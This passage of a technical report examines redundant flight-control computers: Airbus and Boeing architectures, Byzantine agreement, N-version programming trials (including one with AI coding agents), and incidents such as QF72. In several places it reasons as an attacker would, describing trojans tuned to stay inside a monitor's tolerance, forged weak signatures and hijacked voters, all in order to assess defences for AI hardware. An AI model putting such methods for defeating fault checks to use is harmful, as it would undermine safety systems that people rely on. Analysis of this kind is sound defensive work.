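These accounts don't include Airbus's settings, but invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the lanes' readings of elevator angle can differ by up to 0.3 degrees because of sensor errors and 0.2 degrees because of alignment. If the elevator can move at 30 degrees per second and the lanes take readings up to 20 milliseconds apart, timing can add another 0.6 degrees. Healthy lanes could then differ by up to 1.1 degrees, so engineers might choose a tolerance of 1.5 degrees and a confirmation time of 100 milliseconds.

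A steady error of 1.4 degrees never triggers a shutdown, and a sudden runaway triggers one only after a delay. At 30 degrees per second, the elevator takes 50 milliseconds to exceed the tolerance, then moves another 3 degrees during the confirmation time, for a total of 4.5 degrees. Engineers have to check that neither error would make the airplane too hard to handle or overload its structure. If one would, they have to tighten the limits or make the sensors and timing more precise.

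Tighter limits cause more false shutdowns. Every computer in a family has the same settings, so an unforeseen condition such as severe turbulence could push several healthy pairs past the limit and shut them down one after another. Traverse and colleagues say that fine-tuning the monitoring has been difficult, and that overly "talkative" checks burden airlines.

Engineers can accept small undetected errors because accidental faults don't systematically stay within the monitor's tolerance. An attacker who knew the tolerance could design a trojan whose errors stay just inside it. The check on the aircraft's structure and handling would still apply, since it covers any undetected error, whatever the cause. That check works for an elevator because engineers can calculate how much harm a 1.4-degree error does.

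### An upset in October 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's account. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

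Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) reported that one version of the ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when running a recent software release, L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move enough to overload the airplane's structure. Regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous release or replace the computers. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that half the world's A320 family was grounded and that the update was meant to protect against loss of control.

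Radiation can flip a single bit in a chip's memory. If this happens in one lane, the pair should easily catch the error, because the other lane still has the right value. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, guesses that L104 added a function that the other lane did not cross-check, which would mean the pair failed because it did not compare the corrupted value. Daniels had worked on the A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of each critical value so that it could repair a corrupted one. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, and Daniels's guess may prove wrong.

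### The backup controls

If every flight control computer fails, an Airbus pilot still has some control. On the A320, mechanical links run from the cockpit to the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer. The A340-600 replaced the rudder link with an electrical backup that has its own power supply and an analog control module. On the A380, the backup also connects the pilot's stick to the elevators and ailerons.

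Yeh describes the A350's backup system, which takes over if all the primary and secondary computers fail or lose power. It has a separate generator driven by the hydraulic system, and a module that uses simple control laws to move the elevators, rudder and inboard ailerons. The module is digital, while the A380's is analog. An analog circuit runs no program, so it can't share a software bug with the main computers. To avoid shared faults, a digital module needs processors and code that differ enough from theirs.

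Airbus takes no certification credit for the backup, meaning that it doesn't count the backup when calculating whether the airplane meets its safety targets. Traverse and colleagues only outline the reasoning in their 2004 slides. They write that the backup is there to keep the airplane flying safely while the crew restores the computers, and that Airbus expects the need for it to be extremely improbable. Without credit for the backup, the main computers have to meet the targets alone. If Airbus did claim credit, and assumed that the backup failed once in a thousand uses, the computers could fail a thousand times as often and the calculated risk would stay the same. Leaving the backup out keeps it as a reserve against mistakes in that calculation, including a wrong assumption that failures are independent.

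Like the 777's direct mode, the backup doesn't take over by itself when a pair agrees on a wrong command and keeps transmitting.

### Traverse's view in 2026

Pascal Traverse, a coauthor of both Airbus papers, presented *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) in May 2026 at a meeting of IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of specialists in dependable computing. The talk describes fly-by-wire as a disruptive change that Airbus introduced carefully. Fly-by-wire limited the pilot's authority and put software in a critical role, but Airbus used a "proven architecture" and tried the ideas with pilots on a Concorde in 1978 and an A300 in 1983 and 1985. The command/monitor pair was already familiar from Concorde's autopilot.

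Traverse then considers how AI might help in the cockpit, from an adviser in frequent use to a "savior" for rare emergencies. Flight control computers have to meet level A, the strictest grade of development assurance, but for the AI roles Traverse suggests levels B and C, with question marks. The middle role is a virtual copilot that would take over if the crew were incapacitated. Next to it, the slides list limits on what the AI may do and the word "Vote?". A command and monitor pair or a vote needs a second system whose answers should match the first, and Traverse does not say what that system would be for an AI copilot.

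### Boeing and Airbus compared

Boeing used different processors within each computer, which can expose a wrong answer from one of them, but ran the same program on them all. Airbus varied the processors from one computer to another, so that some computers can keep running if one processor design fails. It also varied the software, both within and between computers. A processor design flaw that produces wrong answers is therefore more dangerous to an A320, while a mistake in the source code is more dangerous to a 777. The table compares the two airplanes as they first entered service.

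| Element | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight computers | Three, with three lanes each | Five, with two lanes each |
| Response to a faulty lane | The other two lanes outvote it | The whole computer disconnects and a standby takes over |
| Processors within a computer | Three different types | Same basic design in both lanes |
| Processors across computers | Same three types in each | Motorola in the ELACs, Intel in the SECs |
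| Source code | One program for all nine lanes | Four software packages |
| Functional specification | One for all three computers | Different for the ELACs and the SECs |
| Maker | GEC-Avionics | Thomson-CSF for the ELACs, SFENA and Aerospatiale for the SECs |
| Control without the flight computers | Direct mode through mainly analog electronics, plus mechanical links to two spoiler panels and the stabilizer | Mechanical links to the rudder and the stabilizer |

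## How redundant computers agree when one gives conflicting answers

Voting, including the 777's median selection, protects an airplane only if the healthy computers vote on the same set of values. A computer with a Byzantine fault can send one value to one computer and a different value to another, so that healthy computers reach different results. Researchers at SRI International ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a flight computer funded by NASA.

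### Three clocks in SIFT

NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much less natural stability, so they would need computers to stay under control. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport et al., 1978) describes a system of ordinary minicomputers for such an aircraft. Several computers ran each critical task, and each stored its result in its own memory, which the others could read but not change. A computer that needed the result read the copies, usually three, and used the majority value.

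The computers had to be on the same repetition of a task, so their clocks could differ by no more than about 50 microseconds. Clocks drift, so each computer had to reset its own regularly. Traditionally, each computer read all three clocks and adopted the middle value, but Wensley and colleagues found that one faulty clock could make this method fail. Suppose clock A ticks 10 microseconds before clock B, and faulty clock C sends a distorted pulse that the other two computers detect at different times. The table shows invented times in microseconds.

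| Observer | A's tick | B's tick | C's tick as detected | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 0 | 10 | −5 | 0, its own |
| Computer B | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10, its own |

Each healthy computer finds that its own clock is already in the middle and leaves it alone. The two healthy clocks then drift apart until the system fails. The SIFT team could not dismiss this failure as too unlikely, because nobody could calculate its probability. They also proved that no method of resetting three clocks would work if the faulty one could behave in any way.

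Engineers at Draper Laboratory, which built fault-tolerant computers for NASA and the Navy, found in 1973 that a simple majority of clocks was not enough. Lala and Harper, who worked there, say the laboratory did not realize then that data could cause the same problem.

### Why three computers can't settle it

Suppose computer A reads a switch that shows whether the wheels are on the ground, and sends the answer, 1 or 0, to computers B and C. Healthy receivers must use the same value, and if A is healthy, that value must be the one A sent. B and C therefore send each other the values they received. The table gives three cases, each with one faulty computer.

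| Faulty computer | A sends to B | A sends to C | C reports to B | B reports to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When C is faulty, B receives 1 from A and 0 from C, and it must use 1 because A is healthy. B receives the same messages when A is faulty, so it must use 1 then too. Similarly, C must use 0 when B is faulty, and it receives the same messages when A is faulty, so it must use 0 in both cases. B and C therefore use different values when A is faulty, although both are healthy. More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty computer can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones.

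Lamport, Shostak and Pease present this argument in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about generals who exchange messages before an attack while traitors among them try to prevent agreement. They warn that informal reasoning about such problems often leads to errors, and refer readers to the rigorous proof in their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. According to Lamport's note on that earlier paper, people generally assumed before it appeared that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

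### The 3f + 1 rule

With unsigned messages, a system needs at least 3f + 1 computers to withstand f faulty ones, which means four for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. The proof builds on the fact that three computers cannot withstand one faulty one. If six computers could withstand two faulty ones, three computers could each simulate two of the six. One faulty computer would then corrupt at most two simulated ones, so the three would still reach agreement, which contradicts the three-computer result.

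Four computers can withstand one fault by exchanging messages in two rounds. A sends its value to B, C and D, and each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values. If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct copies of A's value, which outvote whatever D sent. If A is faulty and sends three different values, B, C and D all hold the same three values and apply the same rule to them, so they still agree.

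Distributing one value this way takes nine messages. With seven computers and two possible faults, Lamport and colleagues' method needs three rounds and 156 messages. Lala and Harper note that a fault-tolerant computer can use up to half its processing capacity to manage redundancy.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of units needed. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within 10 minutes of one another. If three generals could do that despite a traitor, they could also reach exact agreement, because the commander could order "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat, and the two times are too far apart to confuse. But three generals can't reach exact agreement if one is a traitor.

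Agreement also doesn't make a value correct. If A's switch is broken, the exchange ensures only that every healthy computer uses the same wrong value. Designers therefore fit several sensors, distribute each reading separately, and have every computer apply the same rule to choose a value from the same set of readings.

### A cracked diode in the Space Shuttle

In May 2008, while crews were loading propellant for Space Shuttle mission STS-124, one of the Shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. NASA's *Test Stories* explains that all four computers were healthy. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all of them over a shared cable. The crack weakened the signal, and as the crack widened, one receiver after another missed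 some of the bits.

A shared cable therefore makes conflicting messages less likely but can't rule them out. Some receivers may read a signal as 1 while others read it as 0, and Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, describes such a signal as having the value "1/2". Four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but NASA says the software for handling disagreements was not designed correctly. According to Lala and Harper, the Shuttle used the two-round exchange only for inputs that its designers considered critical.

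Lamport recounts a 1997 email from a former Boeing employee, who said that the company's airliner designers had known about the work on this problem since 1986 and designed their systems to handle it. But the employee said that Boeing's military aircraft engineers, and those at McDonnell Douglas, did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What the rule assumes about an attacker

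The 3f + 1 rule suits planted faults better than most aviation methods do, because it holds however a faulty unit behaves. Lala and Harper recommend designing for arbitrary behavior because a design that handles only a list of likely faults is so hard to prove safe. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the system may fail only once in a billion hours, fewer than one channel fault in 100,000 can be of a kind the design doesn't handle. They say that a design that tolerates arbitrary behavior covers even "seemingly intelligent malicious behavior".

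The rule assumes a limit on the number of faulty units, and a trojan in a design that all four computers share would exceed that limit.

### What signatures change

The three-computer case depends on a faulty computer being able to misreport what it received. Suppose instead that every message carries a signature that only its sender can produce. If A sends 1 to B and 0 to C, B and C can show each other the signed messages. Both then know that A is faulty, and both use the same default value.

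Lamport and colleagues prove that with signed messages, healthy units can agree on a sender's value no matter how many others are faulty. A system that then votes on its results still needs a healthy majority. Withstanding f faults therefore takes 2f + 1 units, the number Lamport's note gives for signed messages, so three computers can withstand one fault.

The kind of signature a system needs depends on whether it must guard against accidental faults or deliberate attacks. For accidental faults, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a power of two. With 32-bit numbers, a malfunctioning processor would produce the right signature by chance about once in 4 billion attempts. This method doesn't stop an attacker who controls a receiver, because the receiver checks signatures with the inverse of the secret number,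 and the attacker could use simple arithmetic to recover the secret from the inverse and forge the sender's signature. Lamport writes that many designers overlook this simple method and reject signatures because they think they require too much computation, but a system that has to resist trojans needs cryptographic signatures, which do require more computation.

Cryptography doesn't help if the attacker controls the chip that holds the key, because that chip can sign anything in its unit's name. A trojan in the signing chip of every unit could expose all the keys.

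Signatures also don't remove the need for 3f + 1 units when messages can be delayed indefinitely. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a widely known protocol for such networks that Dunham describes in *PBFT*, uses cryptography and still needs more than 3f servers. With n servers, a server can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f servers may never answer. If the silent servers are healthy but slow, f of the replies may come from faulty servers. The n − 2f replies from healthy servers must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f.

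### Exact comparison and tolerances

Once the computers agree on their inputs, they have to compare their outputs. Under exact comparison, healthy computers must produce the same result down to the last bit, and any difference indicates a fault. Lala and Harper list four conditions for this:

- The computers start in identical states.
- They receive identical inputs in the same order.
- They carry out identical operations.
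- They finish within a known time of one another.

With exact comparison, designers don't have to decide how large a difference matters, and even a one-bit error triggers an alarm. It also works for data with no physical meaning, such as a message specifying which task to run next, where "nearly equal" makes no sense. But it requires identical arithmetic, and the easiest way to get that is to use identical processors, which share design flaws.

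Dissimilar processors can round fractional numbers differently, as AI accelerators do, so designers usually compare their results within a tolerance. The right tolerance can change during a flight, because healthy computers agree more closely in level flight than in a hard maneuver. Lala and Harper report that the F-16 fighter's developers had considerable trouble setting the tolerance. They also cite a test of five tolerance-based voting methods against six kinds of fault, in which none was completely adequate.

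An error within the tolerance can do a lot of harm if it accumulates. Suppose two computers calculate an airplane's speed, and the system accepts differences of up to 2 meters per second. The true speed is 250.0, the healthy computer outputs 250.3, and a corrupted one outputs 251.8. The outputs differ by 1.5, so no alarm sounds. If the navigation system uses the corrupted value, its position estimate is off by about 6.5 kilometers after an hour. Accidental errors may partly cancel out over that time, but an attacker can make every error point the same way.

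A third computer would reduce the damage. If it output 250.0, the middle of the three values would be 250.3, and the position error after an hour would be about 1.1 kilometers.

Small differences between processors can become large when a program compares a number with a threshold. Suppose a program changes its landing calculations below 200 feet, and two healthy processors calculate the height as 199.9999 and 200.0001 feet. Only the first switches to the new calculation, so their next commands may differ widely. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that separately written programs can't guarantee consistent results when they make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

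The mechanism for excluding faulty inputs can itself make healthy computers disagree. NASA describes selectors that each take the middle of three inputs and block any input too far from the last value selected. Suppose the limit is 1.0, the outer inputs are 9.1 and 10.9, and the middle one fluctuates around 10. A selector that reads the middle input as 10.15 blocks the low input, while another that reads it as 9.85 blocks the high one. No input is faulty, but the selectors are left with different inputs and may later choose different values.

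### Who checks the voter

A single hardware voter is the simplest arrangement. A circuit that votes on one bit from each of three computers needs only a few logic gates, and engineers can test all eight possible combinations of inputs. But arc42's *n version redundancy*, a software design guide, warns that a faulty voter corrupts every decision, so engineers have to keep the voter simple and check it too. The design depends on someone being able to inspect the circuit and be sure it contains only the voting logic. An attacker who controls the voter can ignore all three computers and output anything. Testing the eight combinations wouldn't reveal a trojan that activates only after a particular sequence of inputs.

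Replicating the voter removes this single point of failure. In SIFT, every computer ran its own vote in software, so a corrupted voter affected only that computer's work, and the others could outvote the result at the next step. Each processor runs both the calculation and the vote, so this approach assumes that most of the processors are sound. A trojan in a processor design they all shared could corrupt every vote.

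Draper Laboratory moved the vote into simpler hardware. Greeley's *An Ada Implementation for Fault Detection, Isolation and Reconfiguration* describes a computer with three processors and three "interstages", isolated circuits that store and copy data. Each channel has a hardware voter that compares the three copies bit by bit. The processors and interstages count as six separate units, so the computer satisfies the 3f + 1 rule for one fault without a fourth processor. The designers had to trust that no more than one unit would fail at a time. The voters would override a single corrupted interstage, but an attacker who corrupted the design of all three could alter every copy before it reached the voters.

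Some systems also have mechanisms that let a majority of channels switch off another channel's outputs. Driscoll calls these "murder mechanisms" and considers them inherently dangerous, because a Byzantine fault can lead healthy computers to shut one another down. Driscoll prefers units that check and disconnect themselves, like the processor pairs in the 777's information management system. An attacker who controlled enough voters could use the shutdown mechanism to remove the healthy channels.

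On the Space Shuttle, the final vote took place in the actuators. According to NASA's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a wrong command to move a control surface to its limit could destroy the vehicle in as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds. The crew could not react that quickly, so four computers sent separate commands to four hydraulic channels, whose forces added together, and three correct channels could overpower a wrong one. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* explains that the actuator bypassed a channel if its pressure differed too much from the others' for a set time. With only two channels left, the actuator bypassed neither, and they could push against each other in a "standoff" until someone reset one by hand.

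This arrangement relied on valves, pistons and pressure sensors, which run no program and are easier to inspect than a processor. But the combined command then went to a power actuator that moved the surface, so an attacker who controlled that part could defeat all four computers. Someone who tampered with the pressure sensors could make the actuator bypass healthy channels.

When flight computers disagree about where a control surface should move, hydraulic force can settle the disagreement. Computers training an AI model instead produce numbers that other computers use, so a chip or a program has to make the final comparison. An attacker who controls that chip or program can pass on a wrong result even if every other chip is sound.

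## Whether separately built versions fail independently

The most thorough tests of whether dissimilar designs fail independently have used N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. Software doesn't wear out, so when programs fail together on the same input, the cause is almost always design mistakes. In nearly every trial, the programs have failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

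### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test appears in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published in 1986. In the experiment, 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. About half were undergraduates and the rest graduate students. Most had worked in computing for only a few months, though a few had years of experience.

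The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It read a set of radar points and checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether the points fitted inside a circle of a given size, to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. They sent their questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

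Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the trial. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program. They estimated that a million inputs equaled about 20 years of real use.

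Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight programs failed together on two.

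Programs written at different universities also failed together, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain the joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them give different answers in borderline cases. More than one student also forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every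 time the second did. Faults that affected a single program were often slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a number in a list. Knight and Leveson blamed the shared mistakes they described on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods rather than on the specification.

Voting still reduced failures roughly 18-fold. Groups of three programs chosen from the 27 failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million.

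### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming in the 1970s, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. N-version programming as UCLA practiced it had strict rules for isolating the teams and handling their questions. The critics also considered the problem too small, with a six-page specification and programs as short as 327 lines, and the 200 acceptance tests too few. In UCLA's own experiment with Honeywell, six teams of two wrote flight control software from a 64-page specification. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical. Joseph added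 that a voting system produces a wrong answer only if a majority of programs make similar errors, so it shouldn't count as a joint failure when programs fail in different ways.

Knight and Leveson replied that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. UCLA had not published failure rates for its flight control programs or tested them for independence. Its programs also had slightly more faults left after development, averaging 1.8 each compared with 1.6 in Knight and Leveson's. UCLA's long specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. On Joseph's point, a voter that receives three different answers has no majority to pass on, and a flight computer that gives no answer has also failed. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested 20 programs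 and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, because the critics had no data that tested it. But the critics were right that careful development can leave fewer shared faults. The University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell later ran a trial using an improved version of UCLA's method. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that no fault in that trial appeared in more than two programs, while one fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in four. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults from the 1986 experiment and concluded that minor differences in working conditions would do little to prevent correlated failures.

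### PODS and the shared specification

An earlier experiment had already exposed many of the ambiguities in Knight and Leveson's specification. The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) used a less polished one. Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. According to Bishop, every fault found by testing the three programs against one another came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, not from design or coding. The teams interpreted some of the unclear passages differently, so five faults appeared in only one program. Two others appeared in two of the three programs, so the two faulty programs could outvote the correct one.

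Ordinary testing tends to miss faults that come from the specification. In a German trial of reactor shutdown software, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. A programmer's slip often produces a wrong result in a simple test, but a misunderstanding is harder to catch because the person who writes the tests may share it.

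Boeing's decision to drop separate software teams for the 777 reflected this concern. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Boeing didn't want to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, because that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

A follow-up to PODS measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. The researchers built versions of the programs in which they could switch each fault on or off, then divided the actual rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently. Some pairs caused failures together far more often than expected, and others far less often.

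Some of the pairs that failed together had nothing obvious in common. Bishop explains that the programs combined several conditions with an "or", so the output was 1 if any of them was true. An error in one condition could affect the output only when all the others were false. Suppose the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and each of two programs independently gets its remaining condition wrong 10% of the time. Each program's output is then wrong on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 100 in a million, because the same inputs expose the errors in both programs.

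The launch interceptor problem contains many such "or" operations. Bishop calculates that they could raise the rate of joint failure ten- to a hundredfold, and suggests that Knight and Leveson's experiment may have been close to a worst case.

### Later trials, including AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models, each writing one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

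The most common mistake again involved geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can often contain them, for example when they lie almost in a line. Programs from different AI companies and in different languages made this mistake. Ron and colleagues also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, which weakens Knight and Leveson's claim that the specification was not to blame.

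| Trial | Programs | Evidence of shared failures | Average effect of voting among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,255 joint failures, 127 expected | About 18 times fewer failures |
| NASA | 20 | One fault appeared in five programs | About 4 times fewer |
| Iowa and Rockwell | 12 | No fault appeared in more than two programs | About 13 times fewer, after one round of acceptance tests |
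| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 429 joint failures, 115 expected | About 3 times fewer |

The figures for NASA and for Iowa and Rockwell come from Bishop. The failure rates for the NASA trial in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a much larger benefit, about 30-fold, but Bishop's figure comes from a statistically unbiased estimate.

Ron and colleagues consider the threefold improvement strong evidence that voting among AI-written programs is useful. However, one program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs instead of 387, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting mostly protected against that program and did little about the faults that many programs shared.

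Programs written by different AI models fail somewhat more independently than programs written by the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, many of them small or fairly old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given when the programs came from more than one model, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the instructions given to the model made almost no difference. Programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed.

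Voting may add less as programs improve. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which found that combining versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable.

### Why independent teams fail together

Programmers don't need to copy one another, or even share a textbook, for their programs to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a simple model:

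1. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program picked at random from them fails on x. This measures how difficult x is.
2. The probability that a random program fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ]. The average counts each input according to how often it occurs in use.
3. Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, one program's failure has no effect on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
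4. Averaging this over all inputs gives the probability that both fail on a random input:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. When difficulty varies, two programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

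Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and each causes 0.1% of programs to fail, while the other 1% are hard and each causes 10.1% of programs to fail.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | θ | Failures of one program, per million inputs | Failures of both, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 990 | 1 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.101 | 1,010 | 102 |
| All | 100% | 0.002 on average | 2,000 | 103 |

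Each program fails on 0.2% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 4 inputs per million (0.002²). The actual figure is 103, and the variance in difficulty across inputs accounts for the other 99. Hard inputs are rare but cause half of each program's failures, so when one program fails, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 0.2% to about 5%.

In the model, adding versions can also make voting less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input. The same is true of hardware units that are more likely to fail than to work.

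Engineers can't use the formula to predict a real system's reliability, because measuring θ(x) would require many separately written programs. The formula also describes an average pair, and actual groups vary widely. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Deliberately different methods

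Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for a team using method A may be easy for one using method B. Each method therefore has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is:

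P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if programs built by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if programs built by one method tend to do well where those built by the other do badly, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B. Each program still fails on 0.2% of inputs, but the two now fail together on only 3 inputs in a million, compared with 4 if they failed independently and 103 if both were written with the same method. Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the overlap between their hard inputs, and the further drop from 4 to 3 adds very little.

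Failures in separately built versions can be negatively correlated. In the PODS follow-up, a fault in one program always produced a wrong 1, and a matching function in another program always produced a wrong 0. Only one of those answers could be wrong on any given input, so the two never failed together. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller applied their model to Knight and Leveson's data, they found a positive correlation.

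Using different methods still helps if they are equally good, because a pair of programs is then expected to fail together less often than a pair built with a single method, even if the correlation is positive. If method B is much worse than method A, however, one program from each may be less reliable than two from A. Littlewood and colleagues also show that a two-out-of-three vote can be less reliable with different methods than with one method for all three programs, so the guarantee for pairs doesn't extend to the arrangement in a 777 flight computer.

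Researchers have applied the same reasoning to shared failures in systems other than software. Chip designers also find some cases harder than others, such as unusual combinations of instructions. Two design teams can therefore make related mistakes even if their companies share no suppliers, although makers of AI chips often share some.

### Two upsets over Western Australia

Two in-flight upsets show how redundant computers can act together on bad information. On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing through about 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its nose pitched up. The airplane climbed to about 41,000 feet, its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning sounded. The crew returned safely to Perth.

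The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the unit that measures the airplane's motion and supplies the data to all three flight computers. This unit has several accelerometers, so it can keep working if one fails. One failed in 2001, and the unit stopped using it. When another failed during the 2005 flight, a software error allowed the unit to use data from the one that had failed in 2001, and it sent false accelerations to the flight computers and the autopilot. The different processors in the 777's flight computers couldn't expose the problem because they all received the same false data.

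The other upset involved an Airbus A330, which has three such units. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the units began sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight computers pitched the airplane down two minutes later in response to spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

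The other two units were working, and the flight computers had a method for rejecting bad readings. They normally used the average of two of the three angle-of-attack values. If either of those two suddenly differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and kept using the last good average. The ATSB found that this method failed when one unit sent two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second could get through as the waiting period ended. The computers then reacted as if the airplane were about to stall. All three primary computers used the same method, so switching control to another would not have removed the flaw.

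Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus redesigned the method. Investigators never found out what caused the unit to send the spikes.

In a third case, on June 14, 2020, all three primary flight computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and used manual braking to stop the airplane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had run on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

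### What the service record can show

Airliners with redundant flight computers have flown for tens of millions of hours, and failures like these have been very rare. This record is good evidence that the airplanes are safe, but much weaker evidence of how much dissimilarity contributes to that safety.

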